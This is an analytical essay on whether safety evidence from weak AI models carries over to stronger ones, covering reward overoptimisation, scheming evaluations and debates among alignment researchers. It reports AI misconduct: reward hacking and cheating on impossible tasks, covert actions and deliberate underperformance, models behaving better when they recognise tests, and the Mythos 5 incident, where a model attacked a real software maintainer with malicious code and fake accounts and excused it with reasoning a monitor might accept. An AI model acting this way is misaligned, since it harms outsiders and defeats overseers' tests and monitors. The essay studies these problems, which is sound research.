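When a small model's behaviour is evidence about a large model's, it is usually because both have a common cause. The developer may train both models on much the same text, hire the same raters and give them the same instructions. If those raters like being agreed with, both models will learn to agree, so sycophancy in one is a sign of sycophancy in the other. The small model's behaviour normally has no effect on the large one unless the developer trains the large model on the small one's outputs.

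Researchers can test a suspected common cause by changing it and retraining the small model. If the sycophancy disappears when the team removes the customer-service transcripts, the transcripts were responsible, and the fault is weak evidence about a large model that will never see them. If the sycophancy disappears only when the team changes the raters' instructions, and the company plans to reuse the original instructions for the large model, the team should expect that model to be sycophantic too.

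The cause of a fault matters most when researchers create the fault on purpose. A model organism is a model deliberately trained to misbehave or to have an odd habit, so that others can study it. Researchers often use model organisms to test interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity to try to work out what it has learned. The tools had done well in these tests, and Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, asked whether that success depended on how people make the organisms. They gave models with about a billion parameters harmless quirks, such as false beliefs about baking cakes or a habit of mentioning submarines in any military discussion. They instilled each quirk in seven ways and tuned the training so that all seven versions showed the quirk about equally often.

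Four interpretability tools then gave very different results on versions that behaved alike. The tools often did worse when the researchers had blended the quirk into the model's ordinary later training, which is closer to how a real fault would arise. They generally did far worse on models that had picked up the quirk by imitating another model's answers. These are small models with trivial quirks, so the results don't show that the tools fail on real faults. But they do make the earlier successes weaker evidence that the tools would find real faults, because a tool could have succeeded on the usual organisms even if it would miss a fault that nobody planted. *How to train your model organism* (2026) addresses this problem by checking, among other things, whether an organism's internal activity looks natural.

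### What one has to know about the differences

Biologists have long had to decide what an experiment on one species shows about another. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined how they do it in *Across the Boundaries* (2008), and Trott reviews his account in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. The simplest policy is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Steel objects that this makes extrapolation easiest for people who know least, because they know of the fewest differences. One remedy is to check first that the two species work alike in the relevant way, but this leads to what he calls the extrapolator's circle. Someone who knew enough about the target species to be sure of the likeness would not need the experiment on the other one. Khosrowi argues in *Extrapolation of causal effects* that recent methods in econometrics fall into the same circle.

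Steel's solution is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the steps by which a cause produces its effect in the model species, then compare only the steps where the two species are likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxins, poisons made by moulds, which cause liver cancer in rats but, as far as experiments showed, not in mice. Researchers could not ethically feed aflatoxins to people to find out which animal was the better model, but they could compare the steps. The first stage of metabolism is similar in all three species. In the second stage, mice break the poison down very effectively, while rats and humans do not. In rats, the remaining poison binds to DNA and causes a particular mutation, which researchers also found in human cells in the laboratory. The rat was therefore the better model. Human cells also showed more of this DNA damage than rat cells, which suggested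 that aflatoxins affect people at least as strongly as they affect rats.

Unlike these biologists, who could examine human cells, AI developers cannot examine the strong model before it is built. But they choose how to build it, so they already know its training text, raters and training objective, and can compare the early steps of the process in advance. They can also compare later steps in models of intermediate size or in the partly trained strong model, but not any step that first appears at the strong model's full ability.

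Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, turned this kind of reasoning into mathematics. They complained that researchers prefer to list threats to a generalisation, which looks prudent, and seldom state the assumptions that would justify one, which invites criticism. Their method has the researcher draw a diagram of what causes what and mark every mechanism that might differ between the two populations. A researcher who leaves a mechanism unmarked is assuming that it is the same in both.

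Suppose a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment x on an outcome y in each age group z, and doctors want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect within each age group is the same in both cities, they can take the results from Los Angeles and weight them by New York's ages:

P\*(y given do(x)) = Σ P(y given do(x), z) × P\*(z)

The sum is over the age groups, the asterisk marks New York, and do(x) means that somebody assigned the treatment instead of letting people choose it.

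Now suppose the researchers recorded language skill, which rises with age, instead of age itself, and New York's scores differ from those in Los Angeles. If that is only because New Yorkers learn the language younger, the result from Los Angeles applies unchanged, but if it is because New Yorkers are older, the result needs adjusting. The scores look the same in either case, so the researchers can't tell from them which explanation is right and have to know already which mechanism differs. If they have to mark every mechanism as possibly different, the Los Angeles trial is no help, and they must run a new one in New York.

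The sycophancy team can use the same formula. Its 4% rate of agreement with mistakes might be an average of 2% on subjects the raters know well and 22% on subjects they don't, with nine in ten test conversations on the familiar subjects. If users of the large model ask harder questions, so that half of their conversations are on subjects the raters don't know, and the rate for each kind of subject stays the same, the large model will agree with mistakes 12% of the time. This forecast doesn't assume that the weak model's overall rate carries over, but it does assume that greater ability leaves the two separate rates unchanged. A careful team would flag that assumption, because a more capable model may be better at working out what raters believe.

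Evidence can still be useful when a mechanism is marked. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) studies cases where data from one setting can only narrow a value in another to a range. A decision-maker can then discard any option whose best possible result is worse than another option's worst possible result. A developer could do the same with training methods whose exact effect on a strong model is unknown.

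### Steinhardt's case for empirical findings

In 2022 Jacob Steinhardt, the computer scientist who had worked with Pan and Bhatia on flawed rewards, argued that empirical findings often hold even when a model changes in kind and not only in size. He took this view even though he had already argued that machine learning keeps producing abilities nobody predicted, so that people cannot forecast its future by extending current trends. Researchers still have to think about which generalisation to draw from a finding and what might stop it from holding.

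Steinhardt's examples from deep learning included adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a network, and data efficiency. From about 2016, researchers found that a network first trained on a large body of unlabelled data needed fewer labelled examples to learn a new task. More and better unlabelled data reduced the number further. Taken to its extreme, the trend implied that a network could learn from a handful of examples, and language models later did so from examples in their prompts. Steinhardt expected the trend to continue even after models became good at long-term planning.

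Steinhardt's third example was a forecast about how networks behave in situations unlike their training. On a scale from 0 (random behaviour) to 10 (exactly the intended behaviour), he put current networks at about 8, provided that the training data was reasonably diverse and the network was already accurate on familiar cases, at around 97% for a yes-or-no task. A network trained only on American streets may misread a French road sign, but it will probably ignore the text or treat the sign as the nearest American one. He argued that a capable network generalises in one of a few sensible ways, so a fairly weak signal is enough to steer it to the right one.

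He applied this to the fear that a model trained on human ratings will learn to fool people instead of doing what they want. Finding the right interpretation of the ratings would be almost hopeless if there were endless possibilities, but should take only a little more information if there are just a few natural ones. He accepted that ratings of a deceptive model's outputs cannot supply that information, but thought there was a good chance that better interpretability tools could.

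He turned to biology for a longer record. The phage group helped found molecular biology by studying bacteriophages, the viruses that attack bacteria. Many biologists of the time worked on more complex organisms, and some doubted that anything so simple could teach them much. The group's work nevertheless led to the discovery of restriction enzymes, which became the basis of genetic engineering. Jacques Monod later studied the single-celled bacterium *E. coli* to work out how genes switch one another on and off, and the essentials also hold in humans, who have some 30 trillion cells.

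Steinhardt himself raised the objection that all life has a common ancestry and neural networks do not. He replied that shared ancestry made the bet on viruses look safe only in hindsight, and that it does not guarantee shared mechanisms, since gene regulation differs somewhat between bacteria and people.

A commenter raised a different objection, that the phage group was looking for mechanisms that also operate in humans, about whom biologists already knew a great deal. In the commenter's view, AI researchers are more like aliens with a quite different biology who study *E. coli* to learn about Earth's intelligent beings, whom they have never met. The aliens might conclude that those beings reproduce by dividing in two and perceive the world mainly through chemical gradients.

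This is the extrapolator's circle again, and it weakens the analogy more than the point about ancestry does. Unlike the phage group, the aliens cannot check their guesses against the target. If they concluded that humans store their heredity in DNA, they would be correct, but they would struggle to tell that good generalisation from a bad one. They could make progress without meeting a human by comparing *E. coli* with yeast and then with a worm, and keeping what the three have in common.

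*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) studies attention heads, the parts of a language model that determine which earlier words it draws on at each point. It follows heads that attend to the word just before the current one through nine training runs at each of four model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. These heads appeared at nearly the same time in every run, after about two billion words or pieces of words, and somewhat sooner in larger models. Their location in the network was much less consistent. A researcher who had studied only one of these models could therefore have generalised well about when the heads form, but not about where they sit. The largest model is still tiny by current standards, so the study shows how to look for findings that hold across models, but not how much larger a model can be before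 they stop holding.

Steinhardt also answered the objection that experiments can't help against a deceptive AI much smarter than people, because it could change its internal workings to defeat interpretability tools and spoil any other measurement. He agreed that nobody could rely on measurements of such a system, but he thought that anyone who had built one would be lost anyway, so the task is to steer training away from ever producing it. His answer is reasonable, and it narrows his claim. Evidence from weak models has to show how deception arises, and researchers have to gather it while they can still trust their measurements.

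### Which of his forecasts can be checked

The forecast about weak signals has been tested most directly, in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments. On language tasks, a poor signal pushed a capable model in the right direction, as Steinhardt expected. The forecast did worst on predicting human preferences, where he most wanted to use it.

Another result supports the idea that models choose among a few natural generalisations. Tice and colleagues tested their multiple-choice questions on GPT-5.2. It chose the misaligned answer less than 1% of the time when instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99% of the time when told to pick what a misaligned AI would choose. A couple of sentences were enough to specify either character. This shows that the model can distinguish the two, but not which one it would adopt unprompted.

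A small signal can just as easily select the wrong generalisation. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, misbehaves in unrelated situations. Tice and colleagues found that such training substantially raised the share of misaligned answers to their questions. The misbehaviour spreads coherently, which fits Steinhardt's picture of a small set of possible generalisations, but these models would not score 8 out of 10 for behaving as intended. The models that learned to mislead evaluators under RLHF also arrived at one of the generalisations that he hoped a little extra information would rule out.

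The evidence on data efficiency is thinner. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, which appeared eight months after his essay, found that reward models hardly beat chance until they had about 2,000 comparisons to learn from. Larger models needed almost as many comparisons to get past that point, although they improved faster afterwards. The researchers noted that other results at OpenAI disagreed. They also varied the size of the models but not the amount of text they were pretrained on, so this is only a loose test. Someone could now test whether the old trend still holds for models that can plan over several days, such as the agents Anthropic used in April.

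It is still unclear whether his hope for interpretability tools is justified. Some of the successes that seemed to support it came from model organisms, and Szablewski and colleagues have given reason to discount those successes.

### A trend that predicts failure

A measured trend is more useful than a general finding because we can measure how far off its predictions are. Guala (2010), in *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing*, calls Steel's method the best analysis of extrapolation so far but suggests that some extrapolations may not need it. Extrapolating a curve that holds across many model sizes may be one such case. The best-known curve of this kind in alignment describes the overoptimisation of a learned reward.

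Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters to imitate its choices.

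They optimised a language model against each imitation in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the imitation picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to score better. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the starting model, and R the gain in true reward, meaning the stand-in's score. The curves that fitted were

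R = d (α − β d) for best-of-n sampling

R = d (α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

The number α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the gains turn into losses. For best-of-n sampling, the true reward peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance. The divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so if α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the peak comes at about 1,400 answers, with a gain of 1.25. Picking the top-scoring answer from 60,000 would require about forty times as many answers and give a gain of only 1.16.

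Gao and his colleagues proposed the first formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000. A successful forecast like this is much better evidence than a curve fitted afterwards. The coefficients also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model, so they could predict the best achievable true reward for different sizes.

The researchers also had a partial explanation. An imitation reward model's score is the true reward plus errors, so picking the highest-scoring answer partly selects for errors that raise the score. Under simple assumptions about the errors, this makes the gain smaller than it looks but never turns it into a loss. The researchers attributed the losses mainly to answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model will keep rewarding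 length well after it stops helping. A team can therefore judge whether the curve applies to its own model by asking whether its reward model will also have to score answers unlike those in its training data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the result to methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these too, with GPT-4's judgments in place of the true reward. A simple quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

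Gao and his colleagues had found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* supplies one. If M is the number of comparisons and K the divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

The smaller of the two sets the limit, so allowing more divergence without collecting more data eventually stops helping and risks overoptimisation. The researchers tested the part about data with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human raters. The formula fitted closely, though for the smallest reward models plain log M fitted almost as well. By the square-root rule, this 500-fold increase in comparisons raises the achievable gain by only about 40%. The experiments selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model and did not train a new one. The researchers have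 not yet tested the rule with human raters.

These trends imply that optimising a strong model ever harder against a fixed reward model will eventually make it worse, and they indicate roughly when. Because this is evidence that a technique will fail, it can transfer to the strong model when the technique does not. Someone who dismisses research on weak models because RLHF breaks down under heavy optimisation is relying on that same research for the claim.

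Such a forecast can also suggest a fix. Gao and his colleagues calculated the effect of covering the same distance d in k equal rounds and training a new reward model for each. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, each round contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is β d log k higher than for a single round. They did not test this, and they expected it to fail for very short rounds.

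They also warned that the curves may break down for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which their own language models were too weak to do. Manipulation would raise the score without raising the true reward, so the losses would probably come sooner than the curves predict. For a strong model that can do this, the measured trend is better read as a minimum for the size of the problem, as the rat results were for aflatoxins.

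## Does good behaviour in today's models count as evidence?

Good behaviour is harder to accept as evidence than a curve that predicts failure, because a dangerous model might also behave well. Since late 2025, alignment researchers have disagreed openly about how much current models' good behaviour reveals about later ones. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, thinks it reveals a great deal. He told Transformer, for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved*, that he left his job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work.

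### Garriga-Alonso's argument

In the classic account of how people lose control of AI, optimising a model heavily for a proxy makes it value something other than what its developers want. Garriga-Alonso reasoned that if this were right, more training should make models behave worse. But developers had since applied more and more reinforcement learning, and models had become more capable and better at doing what their developers intended. He concluded that "intent-alignment is basically happening".

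Garriga-Alonso then addressed cases where models had misbehaved. In one, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had a language model play a stock trader. The model made an illegal trade after one colleague gave it a tip about a secret merger and another said everyone was counting on the model. Garriga-Alonso thought it had simply guessed what its bosses wanted. He cited a result in which firm instructions for or against the behaviour pushed its rate to nearly 100% or nearly 0%.

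Ordinary methods seemed to work on other faults too. Reward hacking, where a model scores well on the training measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture, was rarer than he would have expected from so much reinforcement learning. It also seemed to decline with each release. He also pointed to work by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a model against a lie detector that read its internal activity. The rate of lies fell from 25% to 5%, and the model did not learn to fool the detector.

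He thought the biggest objection was that current models don't try to take over because they are too weak to succeed. He replied that they are also too weak to hide such plans. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and nobody had found one plotting a takeover there. He asked why models should suddenly start having such thoughts. He expected that developers could use each aligned model to help align the next, and that existing tools would "probably suffice", though he said he was not certain and invited counter-evidence.

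Commenters pointed to Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when the prompt asked it to say so if a task was infeasible. This fits poorly with the idea that models stop misbehaving once someone tells them clearly what to do.

Another commenter complained that ChatGPT had invented quotations from a PDF it could not read, and that they looked designed to please him. Someone replied that any invented quotation would look like what he had asked for. Both explanations predict the same output, so the output has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and can't show which is right. Evidence about whether the model had registered that it could not read the file would be more informative.

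### Hubinger's argument

Evan Hubinger, by then the head of alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, published the opposing case at about the same time, in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He had adapted the piece from a document for his colleagues, so it is not a direct reply to Garriga-Alonso. He agreed that most current models are "pretty well aligned", but he thought researchers should revisit each original reason for expecting trouble and ask whether models had yet been in the situation where that trouble would appear.

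One reason was that it is hard to oversee a system smarter than its overseers. Like Leike, Hubinger thought developers had not yet faced this problem. Reviewers sometimes wanted a model's help with long transcripts, but people could still understand what the models were doing.

The other reason was that a model might behave well in situations people can check, but for reasons that lead to bad behaviour elsewhere. Hubinger had described three ways this could come about in early 2024, with a probability that each would prove catastrophic:

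| Source of misalignment | Probability of catastrophe, 2024 | Hubinger's assessment in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on text produces a misaligned model by itself | 5–10% | Looks increasingly unlikely, now 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning brings out a misaligned character | 10–15% | Has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks produces an agent with its own goals | 20–25% | Has hardly been tested |

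The top row is a case of evidence transfer. If pretraining alone made models misaligned, misalignment should have appeared as developers scaled up pretraining, and it did not. At the midpoints of his ranges, Hubinger's revision corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.6 against that hypothesis. He is therefore willing to count good behaviour as evidence against a hypothesis that predicted bad behaviour.

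His argument about characters starts from the fact that a language model can imitate many of them, and that training strengthens those that score well. A weak model is bad at imitating a superintelligent AI, so training favours characters that resemble the AIs of fiction. The misaligned ones are easy to spot because they resort to blackmail and write out their intentions. A stronger model could imitate a superintelligent AI well enough for training to favour that character instead, and a misaligned version might hide its misalignment much better.

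The danger he considered greatest begins when companies, for good commercial reasons, train AI on long tasks such as running a business, where acquiring money and influence helps. Enough of this training produces an agent that pursues its goals consistently over long periods. Most such agents would pretend to be aligned to keep their goals from being changed before deployment. This pretence earns high scores whatever the agent's goals are, so training that rewards only results no longer corrects those goals.

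Hubinger thought that developers had done little of the training this story requires. If so, the good conduct that impressed Garriga-Alonso was about equally likely whether or not the story is true. But as developers train models on longer tasks, continued good behaviour should count against the story, just as it counted against the hypothesis about pretraining. The step about pretending is also open to doubt, since an agent's long-term goals could include being honest with its developers.

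Hubinger was blunter in September 2026, after his colleague Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the industry was racing towards self-improving superintelligence. Singh reported in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that Hubinger agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan" for aligning superintelligence and that it was unclear whether one was on the way. He was particularly worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build more capable versions of themselves. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote at about the same time that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

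Hubinger's statement is consistent with his praise for current models, because it concerns techniques for a much stronger system. It doesn't refute Garriga-Alonso, who thinks developers can reach superintelligence by continuing with what they have and so don't need a separate plan. But it does show that Hubinger, who was well placed to know of a convincing plan, did not know of one.

### Success and failure as evidence

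In 2026 a forum user wrote that the most important question in alignment that experiments can answer is "does alignment work on model X transfer to model X+1?" Someone objected that experiments can show that a technique has failed to transfer, but can't show that it will always transfer, however many times it succeeds, because that claim also covers models nobody has built yet.

This is correct, but it applies to every generalisation about the future, including ones that people sensibly rely on. A developer needs to estimate how much a technique's success should raise the probability that it will work on the next few models, and doesn't need proof that it will work on every later one.

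The answer depends on when one expects the technique to fail, if it ever does. Suppose a team thinks there is a 50% chance that its technique will work on all of the next ten generations of models, and a 5% chance for each generation that it will be the first where the technique fails. If the technique works for five generations, the probability that it lasts through all ten rises to 67%. But the probability that it fails on the next generation also rises, from 5% to 6.7%. After nine successes, these probabilities are 91% and 9%.

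The team is right to become more confident in its technique, but it would be wrong to conclude that the next step has become safer. Garriga-Alonso's optimism resembles the 91%, and the forum reply's caution resembles the 9%. If the team had expected most failures to come early, the risk at the next step would fall with each success. If it had been sure that no failure could occur before the tenth generation, it would have learned nothing from the first nine successes.

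A failure is less decisive than the reply suggests, because a repaired recipe might still work. The reply's other arguments are harder to answer. One thing breaking is enough to show danger, but showing safety requires evidence about everything that must go right. If a system is safe only when 20 separate things work, and a developer is 95% sure of each, the chance that all of them work is only 36%, assuming they are independent. As the reply also pointed out, people may take an irreversible step because the new system differs from everything before it, which is when past experience is least informative.

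### Expecting AI "to look pretty great until it explodes"

In an earlier forum exchange, from the time of GPT-4, two participants discussed whether pessimists have to revise their views when models behave well. One expected AI "to look pretty great until it explodes", and considered this a core part of the argument that alignment is difficult. The other replied that a theory compatible with anything before the explosion loses credibility relative to any theory that predicts the present more precisely.

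The pessimist replied that both theories predicted the same near future, so observing it should support them equally. Evidence that could distinguish them would come later, possibly when everyone was dead. If people were still alive in 20 or 30 years, the pessimist would count that in the optimist's favour.

The pessimist's reply is sound as a point about probability, since the likelihood ratio between the two theories would be 1. But this means the pessimist can't count good behaviour as support either. If a theory is compatible with anything observed before the catastrophe, no such observation can refute or support it, so its credibility has to come entirely from the arguments for it. A third participant accepted this and wrote that people should judge the classic worries by their arguments, since those worries were always about much more advanced systems. In this view, applying them to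 GPT-4 is like judging a theory of Go by a move in chess.

Another commenter noted that "it will look great" is not the same as "anything can happen". A person who expects AI to look great should be surprised when it looks bad. Anyone who takes each scandal as a sign of doom must also take each success as at least weak evidence against it, even if they expected the success. Suppose somebody thinks there is a 50% chance that a strong model will be misaligned, and that a bad test result, which has a 20% chance, would raise this to 80%. A good result must then lower it to 42.5%, because the two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are, have to average out to the original 50%.

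The optimist in the exchange also denied that the two theories made the same predictions. If human goals were as hard to specify as many people had feared, getting GPT-4 to help with ordinary requests should have been very hard. If an AI could not reason reliably about its own outputs without deep philosophical progress, training a model on its own judgements of its answers should have gone badly. Both worked fairly well. These results count against the specific theories that predicted trouble, but the pessimist could hold a different theory, and said GPT-4 had turned out about as expected.

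Someone then asked the pessimists when RLHF would break down, arguing that it matters a great deal whether this happens below or above human ability. One pessimist expected it to fail in opaque systems that are highly aware of their own situation and act very independently. He thought GPT-4 was opaque but only moderately aware and not very independent. He added that the failure would not look like a clumsy chatbot taking its instructions too literally, because the systems he had in mind would not be stupid.

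That answer makes the theory testable, because each further success with RLHF should count against it as models become more aware and independent. In a later discussion, one participant saw little reason to change their mind because they had expected RLHF to seem to work for years. Another thought that models had kept a decent character across a surprisingly wide range of situations, even after developers trained them to reason for far longer. They estimated that this was worth about one bit of evidence, a likelihood ratio of 2, but still considered the overall situation unreasonably dangerous.

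### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness makes good results weaker evidence of alignment. A misaligned model that recognises a test has a reason to behave well in it, so a good result becomes likely whether or not the model is aligned.

Let a be the probability that a misaligned model recognises a test, and let m be the probability that it misbehaves if it doesn't. Assume that it always behaves well when it does recognise the test. It then passes with probability

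a + (1 − a)(1 − m)

Suppose an aligned model always passes, m is 90%, and a developer starts with a 50% probability that the model is aligned:

| Chance that a misaligned model recognises the test | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Probability of alignment after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 91% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 65% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 52% |

The same test goes from strong evidence to almost none, even if the model scores perfectly every time. More tests of the same kind add little evidence, because a model that recognises one as a test will probably recognise the others. A failed test is still decisive in this example, since only a misaligned model can fail.

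A model's awareness that it is being tested is a problem only if it changes the model's behaviour. An aligned model may notice a test and behave exactly as it would have anyway. Counting how often models mention tests doesn't show whether they would have behaved differently had they not noticed. When the UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether models would sabotage safety research, it could not rule out that awareness of the tests had changed the models' behaviour.

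### Training against covert action

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research tried to train away scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers don't share. They measured covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. The training taught two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider written rules against such conduct before acting. The researchers then tried to find out whether the models' awareness of being tested explained the results.

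The researchers used 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, designed to differ from the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini, but some serious failures remained.

The models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in an alignment test. The researchers found that awareness of a test made covert actions less common, and lack of awareness made them more common. They therefore could not rule out that awareness accounted for at least part of the improvement.

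Better recognition of tests is less likely to account for the whole drop. Suppose that o3 never recognised a test before the training, that it never acted covertly when it recognised one, and that the training changed only how often it did so. It would then have to recognise 97% of the tests after training for its rate of covert action to fall from 13% to 0.4%. If it had already recognised some tests before, it would have to recognise an even larger share afterwards. This is possible, since a model may recognise a test without writing that it has, but it is a demanding condition. The experiment is decent evidence that the training improved these models' conduct, and weaker evidence about how much it would improve their conduct in ordinary use.

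### Mythos 5 and the models after it

A test that went wrong in July 2026 made good behaviour in later models even harder to interpret. UK AISI was testing the hacking ability of Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to approved organisations. As Kumari described in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, the model had to retrieve protected information from a simulated network. When its attempts failed, it turned to a real software project on the open internet. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attack caused no real-world harm.

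During the test, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model attacked because it believed these people were part of the exercise. Models on long tasks periodically summarise their progress so they can continue without rereading everything. The researchers took such a summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue in a simulation.

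After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually gave the correct answer when asked directly, saying that an attack was outside its task and would harm a real person. But it attacked in every sample, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

Garriga-Alonso claimed that models behave well once they know what their developers want, and the explicit instruction did reduce attacks from all of the samples to 12%. It might have worked better in a prompt, where developers more often put such instructions, than in the model's own summary. But the other evidence had no measurable effect on the attacks, even though the model could work out from it that attacking was wrong.

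The model's written reasoning was also less reliable than his argument requires. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for AI coding assistants, but human programmers use such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid justification, and all of those they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They interpreted this as motivated reasoning, probably to finish the task. A monitor that reads the reasoning might accept such excuses, and Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a separate incident for this reason. The Indian Express reported in *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* that Anthropic said its internal systems would have immediately flagged the behaviour in the AISI incident.

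To learn how common such attacks were, the AISI team built 100 simulated hacking challenges and ran eight models from Anthropic and OpenAI through them. The table gives the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason in its written reasoning when it held back:

| Model | Developer | Attempted attacks | Main reason for holding back |
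|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
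| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mainly because an attack looked too difficult. Its successors, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, attacked more often. In this case, the weaker model's good behaviour was partly due to a lack of ability, as the pessimists suppose in their objection to Garriga-Alonso.

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less, which fits his observation that developers correct faults from one release to the next. But these models suspected much more often that they were in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in its reasoning in only 2% of runs, and it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases when the researchers asked it afterwards. The researchers concluded that they could not confidently credit the decline in attacks to better alignment.

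### Rival explanations of the decline

One explanation is that Anthropic's later training made the models more respectful of limits. The models' stated reasons for holding back fit this, although the models' honesty is itself in question. The attack rates also support this explanation. If Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it recognised a test, and otherwise attacked as often as Mythos 5, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests to reach a rate of 0.3%.

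Another explanation is that the later models behave well mainly because they recognise alignment tests. Reading the replays of the original incident, the team found that models which suspected such a test generally did not attack, and thought this might partly explain Opus 5.5's good record there. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did much worse in the replays than in the 100 challenges, frequently attacking in situations where, when asked directly, they said an attack would harm real people. Their results show that a misbehaviour rate of 1% or less in one set of tests does not guarantee restraint in another. They don't prove that test awareness produced the low rates elsewhere, because the replays started from a summary in which Mythos 5 had already prepared its attack.

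Both explanations could be partly true. Training might also have made the models think more carefully about their situation, so that they noticed both the limits of the task and the signs of a test. Awareness of being tested and good behaviour would then rise together without one causing the other.

Bad results also need interpretation, since a model may attack only because it thinks that nothing around it is real. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate might overstate how often it would attack real people. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% of runs and the other models in fewer than 10%. Even so, Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such attacks as important evidence of misalignment. Mythos 5 called its real victims simulated, and some models think they are in a simulation during ordinary use.

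A better experiment would vary awareness while keeping the model and the task the same. Researchers could make the challenges realistic enough that Mythos 5.1 suspects a test as rarely as Mythos 5 did. If its attack rate stayed near 0.3%, the case for better alignment would be much stronger. If it rose towards 60%, awareness would be the more likely explanation. The AISI team is already working on more realistic simulations. An easier check is to compare runs of the same model on the same challenge with and without signs of awareness, but this misses awareness that never appears in the written reasoning.

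Interpretability tools might catch some of that hidden awareness. Hubinger hopes they can, because a more capable model is better at acting aligned but not obviously better at avoiding the thought that it is acting. Researchers would first have to show that the tools work on models with faults that nobody planted. Hubinger also recommends testing models on records of real work inside AI companies, which should be harder for them to distinguish from ordinary use. He expects models to eventually recognise these tests too, because the records are always of past work, which differs systematically from new work.

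## What do alignment researchers learn that outlasts the models they study?

Researchers have to build tests from records of real work and replace the tests once models can recognise them. Whether practising this on weak models will help them do it with strong ones depends on the skill, because some of what researchers learn goes out of date within a year and some has little to do with any particular model.

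Engineering know-how is the ability to get a training run or a test working. Much of it applies to only one family of models. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reprints an experienced safety researcher's plan for making Gemma 2, a small Google model, more honest under pressure. The plan specifies a slow way of running one part of the network, because the faster ways skip a step that this family needs, which spoils the training. Knowing this could save someone days of confusion with Gemma 2 but doesn't help with most other models.

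Experimental craft is the ability to design experiments whose results people can trust. The plan is to train the model to stick to the truth when a user pushes it towards a falsehood, but also to include cases where the user pushes it towards the truth. Without these, the model might learn to contradict everybody, as in the earlier sycophancy example. The same precaution makes sense for any model that learns from examples.

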